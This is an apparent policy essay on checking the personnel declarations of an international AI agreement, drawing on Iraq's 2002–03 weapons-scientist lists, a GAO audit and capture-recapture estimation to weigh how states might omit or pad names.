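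*Splitting duties* can get around any threshold. A manager who needs approval for 20,000 chips can ask 20 colleagues to approve 1,000 each, so none reaches the limit. A developer can also divide an administrator's powers between two people so that neither can start a run alone. Paragraph 2 covers both cases with "alone or together with others", provided the schedule adds up all approvals for the same project. The draft by Scher and colleagues groups chips in a similar way, counting them as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast links between them or work together on the same task.

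Requiring two people to approve something dangerous is good security practice, but under this wording a company that does so must list both, while a careless company lists only one. Still, the extra names are few, and the second approver is a useful witness because a violation would need that person too.

The last words of paragraph 2 cover a form of splitting that will become more common. A developer could hand the allocation of chips to an AI system and claim that no person performs the function. Under the clause, whoever instructs the system performs it.

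### What a long list costs

Names are personal data, and Scher warns that badly protected verification measures could lead to security leaks and excessive surveillance. The form should use staff numbers instead of administrators' names and leave out anything else the verifier doesn't need, such as home addresses and family members.

Poaching is a more ordinary risk. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers in frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million. With a gap that large, a developer could hire an inspector who had read its competitors' declarations and use that knowledge to recruit their staff. The chemical weapons inspectorate limits its staff to seven years' service, and an AI body with the same limit would regularly lose people who knew the lists. A waiting period before they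 could join a developer would reduce the risk but make inspectors harder to hire.

Scher also worries about political misuse, including repression and the suppression of legitimate research. A government could use its declaration to decide whom to refuse a passport, and a rival could use it to pick targets for sanctions or blackmail. Paragraph 7 binds the verifier but not the declaring state. Extending it to the state would achieve little, because a government that wants to stop its leading engineers from travelling already knows who they are. It is less likely to have noticed a vendor's project lead or a night-shift technician, so the people near the bottom of a long list have more to lose from being on it.

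The risk is greater still if the verifier is the other superpower. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors in 95 per cent of cases. An agreement between the United States and China alone would probably do the same, and each side's officials would then receive the other's names directly. Both governments might insist on a much shorter Schedule A than they would send to a neutral body.

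Krawec argues that developers will cooperate more readily if their declarations stay private, as states' declarations to the nuclear agency do. But restricted access was one of the weaknesses the experts on the biological forms complained about, since outsiders can't spot errors in a document they never see. As a compromise, states could publish the counts and company entries, except for codenames, and keep Schedule A confidential. A local journalist might then notice, for example, that a datacentre declared with 40 staff has a car park for 200.

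Inspectors' time is the firmest limit on how many people a declaration can cover. The chemical weapons inspectorate has about 100 inspectors for the whole world. Baker and colleagues recommend that every employee's visit to the verifier last equally long, so that nobody can identify a whistleblower by the length of the meeting. That is sensible, but it means each additional person takes as much time as the first, however unimportant their role.

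### A worked case

A hypothetical developer employs 3,500 people besides its researchers, who would have their own entries. Two cloud companies host its clusters, with 800 staff working on site or in support. Vendors supply 8,000 annotators, including their managers, and 60 outsiders test its models.

| Group | People | Named | How the rest appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-research employees | 3,500 | 25 managers and 35 administrators | Counted, or in the single figure for people left out |
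| Staff of the two hosts | 800 | 30 with lasting administrator rights or power to reserve chips | Counted |
| Annotators and their managers | 8,000 | 24 project leads | Company entries |
| Outside testers | 60 | 12 with safeguards removed or access to weights | Company entries |
| Total | 12,360 | 126 | |

The 126 names are about 1 per cent of the total. The figure for managers is low, and the case leaves out their assistants and the recruiters for research teams. Doubling the number of managers and adding 25 assistants and 10 recruiters would bring the list to 186 names, which is still only 1.5 per cent.

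If two inspectors meet each named person once a year and each spend half a day per meeting, including travel and notes, the 126 meetings would take about 1,000 working hours, or 0.6 of one inspector's year. Ten such developers would require six inspectors. Naming all 12,360 people would require more than 60 inspectors for this developer alone.

If the negotiators name all 800 of the hosts' staff, the list grows by 770 names to 896, about 7 per cent of the total. Meeting everyone on it would take four and a half inspectors for one developer and 45 for ten, nearly half as many as the chemical weapons inspectorate has for all the countries it covers.

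The extra names don't add any witnesses. The same 800 people see the same halls whether or not a foreign official knows what they are called, and counted staff have the same right to report a violation. Nor does the verifier need the names in order to choose whom to meet. Say that 20 of the 800 work in a hall where the developer is secretly training a model. If the verifier picks 40 people at random from the sealed rosters, the chance that at least one of the 20 is among them is about 65 per cent. The chance would be exactly the same with a full list of names, and 40 meetings take a fifth of one inspector's year. (Meeting a witness isn't the same as hearing the truth from one, but a name on a form doesn't help with that either.)

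The 770 names do let the verifier follow people after they leave. A hidden datacentre needs technicians, and some might come from declared sites. If a quarter of the 770 change jobs each year, about 190 people would leave, and the verifier could look for the few who don't seem to have taken another job. This would be very useful if technicians' skills were as rare as those of the people who design training runs, but a violator can hire technicians from any bank or telephone company, whose staff aren't on any list. The 30 people already named include those with unusual skills or powers.

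Names would also help the verifier notice when two hosts count the same crew. If one company ran both sites, it could drive 50 technicians from one to the other before an inspection, and each count would look right. Here too, inspecting both sites on the same day would be a simpler remedy.

So in this case the shorter list with sealed rosters is the better trade-off, with two exceptions. If a small site has only 15 people, naming them all has almost no downside, and picking them at random hides nobody. And if inspectors find more people at a site than its host declared, the verifier should be able to demand the names of everyone there for a year or two. That gives the host a reason to count properly on a form that would otherwise be easy to fill in badly.

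## Checking a submitted list for missing people

A state can leave people out of even a well-designed form. To find them, the verifier has to compare the declaration with evidence from other sources. UN inspectors tried this in Iraq in 2002 and 2003, when they asked the government to name everyone who had worked on its banned weapons.

### Iraq's lists

UN Security Council Resolution 1441 brought weapons inspectors back to Iraq in November 2002, after earlier inspections from 1991 to 1998. A UN commission, UNMOVIC, covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covered nuclear work. The resolution entitled both bodies to the names of everyone currently or formerly associated with the weapons programmes and the sites that served them, with no minimum rank.

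On 7 December Iraq submitted a general declaration of more than 12,000 pages, which contained little new about weapons. Blix asked for the names five days later. On 28 December he received more than 500, according to an IAEA statement (2002). UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) calls the list "inadequate" because it lacked some people whom Iraq had named in an earlier declaration. The inspectors could find those omissions just by comparing the two documents.

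On 27 January Blix told the Security Council that Iraq had named about 400 experts in biological and chemical weapons, while the reports of the earlier UN mission linked more than 3,500 people to those programmes, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. The two figures probably don't measure the same thing. A report can link a lorry driver to a weapons programme even if he isn't an expert, and the resolution didn't define "associated".

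Iraq supplied more names in February, including people who had helped destroy chemical, biological and missile material in the summer of 1991. Iraq had destroyed it without inspectors present and could not document this properly, so witnesses were the next best evidence. On 6 March UNMOVIC pointed out that Iraq had still named fewer than 132 specialists for its entire chemical weapons programme. UNMOVIC's own databases listed over 325 people in research or responsible production jobs at one site, Muthanna. Iraq's list therefore covered at most about 40 per cent of the people inspectors already knew of there.

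Eight days later Iraq sent 183 more names (IAEA, 2003). Together the two chemical lists had at most 314 names, still fewer than UNMOVIC had for Muthanna alone. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the American-led invasion began two days later.

Even with a full list, the inspectors would still have had trouble getting people to talk. UNMOVIC sought interviews with people named in its own records, as Blix explained in a March speech reproduced by the Acronym Institute. But when it asked 28 people to come without government observers, none agreed at first. Inspectors ultimately received 31 lists of scientists and held 14 of the 54 private interviews they requested, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

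After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned its scientists. Its 2004 report concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and found no credible sign of renewed production, so the missing names had not protected a hidden stockpile. However, the group also found that Iraq's intelligence service had run undeclared laboratories between 1991 and 2003, where it tested poisons, mainly for its own operations. Comparing Iraq's list with old staff records from Muthanna would probably not have revealed these laboratories, because a different organisation ran them.

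An omission is weak evidence of a violation, because officials may have lost records, read the request narrowly or feared for the people they named. Iraq's corrections also took 11 weeks. An AI agreement could give a state, for example, 30 days to correct an omission before the verifier treats it as a breach, so that a clerk's mistake doesn't cause a crisis and the state can't keep supplying names one batch at a time.

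UNMOVIC could judge the lists only because its predecessor had spent seven years collecting names. The verifier of a new AI agreement would have no such record unless it started building one before the first declarations were due.

### Names that don't belong

A list can also be too long. In December 2007 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed an Energy Department scheme that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. The department said it had engaged more than 16,770 scientists. The auditors examined 97 projects with about 6,450 participants and found that more than half claimed no weapons-related experience. About 15 per cent were born in 1970 or later, so they were too young to have contributed much to Soviet weapons.

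The participants had stated their experience on forms, so nobody needed to spy on the institutes to discover this. The department had counted everyone it paid, and the total looked like an achievement. The institutes also had a reason to include younger staff, who brought in money too.

A state may add unnecessary names to its declaration of AI personnel to look cooperative, or to hide a few important engineers among many unimportant ones. If 300 of the 900 people listed are irrelevant, about a third of the inspectors' randomly chosen meetings will be wasted. Simple date checks would catch some of this padding. For example, an engineer can't have run a company's largest cluster for six years if the company built it two years ago.

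### Sources for a second list

The verifier should know who could have altered each record it uses. A developer keeps its own payroll, badge records and access logs, which cover nearly everyone who works there. The verifier can compare these records with one another and with the declaration. Someone who enters a locked floor every day but isn't on the payroll probably works for an agency. Someone on the payroll whose badge and account show no activity for three months may be on leave or working at an undeclared site. To hide someone, the developer would have to make matching changes in systems that different departments run. It could do this, especially if its government ordered it to, so comparing internal records is more likely to reveal mistakes than deliberate omissions.

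Invoices and cloud contracts are harder to falsify than internal records because two companies hold copies. If a labelling vendor in one country declares a developer in another as its client, and the developer's country doesn't list the vendor, one of the declarations is wrong. Requests for technical support can also identify the engineers who run a rented cluster. These records won't help if a front company placed the order, or if the developer owns its datacentre and labels its own data. Two companies in the same country might also change their copies together.

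Baker and colleagues include financial audits, suppliers' documents and public information among 15 supplementary checks that a determined state could get around. They still see some value in these checks, because getting around a weak one may expose the state to a stronger one. For example, a state that needs forged invoices may have to make an accountant an accomplice. Another of the 15 checks is whether a claim makes sense for the organisation making it. Their example is an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing power on weather simulations. A developer that declared 50,000 chips and only two administrators would deserve similar suspicion.

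Checking a list against public sources doesn't require the developer's cooperation. According to Krawec, the nuclear agency's software searches news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media for relevant keywords, and updates its collection twice a day. The software tags each item by country and facility, and analysts typically spend five minutes to an hour a day confirming or discarding the items. The agency compares the results with states' declarations and inspectors' findings. Krawec proposes a similar public database for AI, which researchers could build without any government's consent. It would include patents, research papers and conference proceedings, so it could also produce a list of names.

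Such a list would mostly contain researchers. Technicians and office administrators seldom publish, and not every developer credits individuals. Professional networking sites cover more occupations, but people exaggerate their roles or forget to update their profiles. Coverage also differs by country. LinkedIn closed its last service for mainland China in 2023, so a check based on LinkedIn profiles would test an American declaration much more thoroughly than a Chinese one. Without Chinese sources of similar quality, the verifier would find more omissions in the more open country and might mistake that for worse behaviour.

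Interviews can fill some of these gaps. An inspector could ask each person whom they worked with most often in the past three months, then check whether the declaration includes those colleagues. This finds people with no public profile, including contractors the developer forgot to list. It is also the method most likely to reveal how the developer organises its research, so the two sides would have to agree on the exact question in advance. Interviews won't find a team whose members never meet declared staff, and employees can be coached to name only colleagues who are on the list.

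The best comparison depends on the group:

| Group | Evidence to compare with the declaration | People it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Managers who allocate chips | Approvals in purchase and allocation records | An adviser who gives instructions orally |
| Cloud and datacentre staff | The host's payroll and gate records, and the customer's contract | Staff at a site that neither company declared |
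| Chip and cluster engineers | Patents, papers and former employers' lists of leavers | Retired engineers and people who use false names |
| Labelling project leads | The vendor's invoices and the developer's payments | Leads at a vendor hired through a front company |
| Outside testers | Accounts with access to unreleased models, and published test reports | Someone who borrows a colleague's login |
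| Support staff | Payroll, badge and office-account records | Someone on another company's payroll who works remotely |

### Estimating how many people are missing

Comparing two lists reveals some missing names and can also give a rough idea of how many people are missing from both. Biologists use the same technique, *capture-recapture*, to count fish. They catch, mark and release some fish, then later catch a second batch. They use the share of marked fish in the second batch to estimate what share of the whole population they marked the first time.

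Suppose that a state declares 600 people, and that the verifier has an independent list of 150 people who should be in the declaration. If 120 names are on both lists, the declaration includes 80 per cent of the people whom the verifier found independently. If it also includes 80 per cent of everyone else, 600 is 80 per cent of the total:

600 × 150 / 120 = 750

So about 150 people are missing. The verifier knows 30 of them by name, and the other 120 are on neither list. Even if both lists were random samples, chance would make this estimate uncertain by roughly 50 people in either direction.

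The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more or less likely to be on the other. This assumption is weakest when a state is hiding people. Suppose another 250 people work in a secret unit, and the state has kept them out of the declaration and every public record. The verifier still sees 600, 150 and 120, so it still calculates a total of 750. The true total is 1,000, and 400 people are missing from the declaration instead of 150. The formula can only estimate the number of people who had some chance of appearing on each list.

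An honest state could cause the same error without hiding anyone, because some groups are easier to find than others. Assume that half of the 600 declared people do research and half do other work, and that the verifier built its own list mainly from published credits:

| Group | Declared | Independent list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 300 | 120 | 114 | 316 |
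| Everyone else | 300 | 30 | 6 | 1,500 |
| Both groups in one calculation | 600 | 150 | 120 | 750 |

The list of researchers is almost complete, but most of the other staff seem to be missing, and the combined figure of 750 doesn't show this. Six matches are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the true number of other staff could easily be 1,000 or 2,500, but the verifier would know where to look next. It should therefore calculate each group separately, and it needs independent sources for the groups that seldom appear in public.

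Ordinary mistakes push the estimate up instead. If a clerk misses 10 matches because names are spelled differently, the overlap falls to 110 and the estimate rises to 818. The estimate is also too high if the verifier's list includes people who don't belong in the declaration. If 20 of the 30 unmatched people turn out to have left the industry long ago or to do work outside the coverage rule, the independent list shrinks to 130 names and the estimated total drops to 650, with only 50 people missing. The verifier should therefore ask about the unmatched names before telling anyone that 150 people are missing.

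Asking about a name that came from a spy may expose the spy. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general problem with intelligence, since a government that reveals what it knows may also reveal how it found out. If only three colleagues knew that an engineer had joined a secret team, a question about her would put all three under suspicion. The verifier could mix such names with others from public sources, or withhold them and use them only to decide which site to inspect.

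A state can also defeat the estimate if it knows who is on the second list. It could declare everyone in the verifier's public database and omit only people who aren't there. All 150 names would match, and the formula would give a total of exactly 600, implying that nobody was missing. That is a drawback of making Krawec's database public, although doing so also lets outsiders check declarations. The verifier could keep a separate, unpublished list from sources that the state can't easily guess. It could deposit a sealed copy with a neutral party before the declaration arrives, so that the state couldn't accuse it of inventing names afterwards.

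With a third list, statisticians can test whether two of the lists depend on each other, but the estimate still depends on how they model it. In 2003 Peru's truth commission used three lists of victims to estimate that about 69,000 people had died in the country's internal conflict, nearly three times as many as it had documented. In 2019 the economist Silvio Rendón reanalysed the data and estimated about 48,000. With AI personnel the numbers would be much smaller, and one government might have arranged for the same people to be missing from all three lists. Capture-recapture is a reasonable way to decide which groups to investigate, but an estimate of 150 missing people isn't reliable enough to support an accusation.

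### Whether anyone can show that no other team exists

Harack and colleagues doubt that verification through people can do much against a determined state, and in a footnote they call monitoring the relevant people "likely infeasible". A state can convincingly account for what a declared team does, but it will find it very hard to show that no other team is doing the forbidden work. Blix faced a similar difficulty in Iraq and told the Security Council that inspectors did "not know every cave and corner", according to the text of his briefing in the National Security Archive.

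Harack and colleagues argue that interviews don't solve this problem, because they work only if the people the verifier meets know about a violation and want to reveal it. The state can keep those who know away from the verifier or choose loyal people for the secret work. Harack and colleagues also consider a more ambitious whistleblower scheme, in which everyone in a designated group regularly travels to a neutral building. Each person might convey as little as a yes or a no, and a system would combine the answers before either government saw them. Even then, the state could hide the work from the whole group or quietly threaten people's families.

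They also discuss having AI systems watch key staff continuously. The state would still have to prove that no one else could break the agreement, and the monitoring data would be an extremely valuable target for spies. They conclude that whistleblower schemes can help in fairly open settings, such as university research in an open society, but not with armed forces or secret government projects. Aaron Scher, whose own catalogue relies heavily on monitoring researchers, is a co-author, but according to the report its authors don't all agree with every claim.

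The objection is right about secret state projects. Iraq's intelligence laboratories are an example of what a list can miss. If a country has few independent employers and little public information about its engineers, the second list will be poor, and people in a secret team will be missing from both that list and the submitted one.

Harack and colleagues prefer to verify AI chips, partly because they are easier to count. The world's supply is finite, so the more chips a state accounts for, the smaller any hidden project can be. *How to Catch a GPU* suggests this advantage is smaller than it seems. It concludes that as violations require less computing capacity, finding hidden capacity becomes the part of verification most likely to fail. In one test, a classifier using satellite images found every datacentre above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100 chips) and none of the smaller ones in the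 sample.

Production figures set an upper limit on the number of hidden chips, but there is no equivalent limit for people. If a verifier has accounted for 95 per cent of all chips, a hidden project can have at most 5 per cent. But when a verifier has accounted for 95 per cent of 1,000 known experts, the remaining 50 might be enough for a secret project, and universities may have trained others whom nobody has counted.

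Baker and colleagues claim little more for personnel checks than Harack and colleagues do, and are also unsure how well such checks work against a few loyal accomplices. (Miles Brundage is an author of both papers.) But Baker and colleagues combine the checks with three technical layers, which use security features in chips or devices attached to the chips. Personnel checks also protect the technical layers, since a state that wants to defeat a chip's security features needs people to find a weakness, tamper with the chips or substitute an altered design.

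Some of that tampering would have to happen at declared factories and datacentres, where the verifier can know who works there and choose whom to meet. The objection that a state can hide an entire team is weaker at those sites. It is strongest when the violator has both hidden chips and hidden people, because the violator then doesn't have to touch anything the verifier monitors.

How much the personnel checks add depends on whether they fail in the same cases as the technical checks. Suppose, for illustration, that the technical checks would miss a particular violation 20 per cent of the time and the personnel checks would miss it 70 per cent of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both would miss it 14 per cent of the time. If any state able to evade the technical checks could also keep its people quiet, the figure would stay at 20 per cent. Capture-recapture has the same problem,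 because a second source helps only if it can reveal something the state hid from the first.

Harack and colleagues recommend building agreements around declarations because finding a discrepancy is easier for the verifier than discovering a violation from nothing. Suppose the verifier finds a cluster engineer at an unknown company who is missing from her state's list. The state has then made a false or incomplete statement, and the verifier can demand an explanation even if it has no idea what she is working on. Without a list, it would have no discrepancy to point to. The omission would matter most if the state had already had its 30 days to correct the list.

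A verifier that finds no discrepancy shouldn't certify that the list is complete. For states that accept only its basic inspections, the nuclear agency concludes each year that the nuclear material they *declared* remained in peaceful use. It extends the conclusion to all nuclear material only for states that have given it wider access, and only after a longer evaluation. An AI verifier could likewise limit its report to what it checked, for example by stating that it found no unexplained omissions among 150 names from sources the state had not seen.
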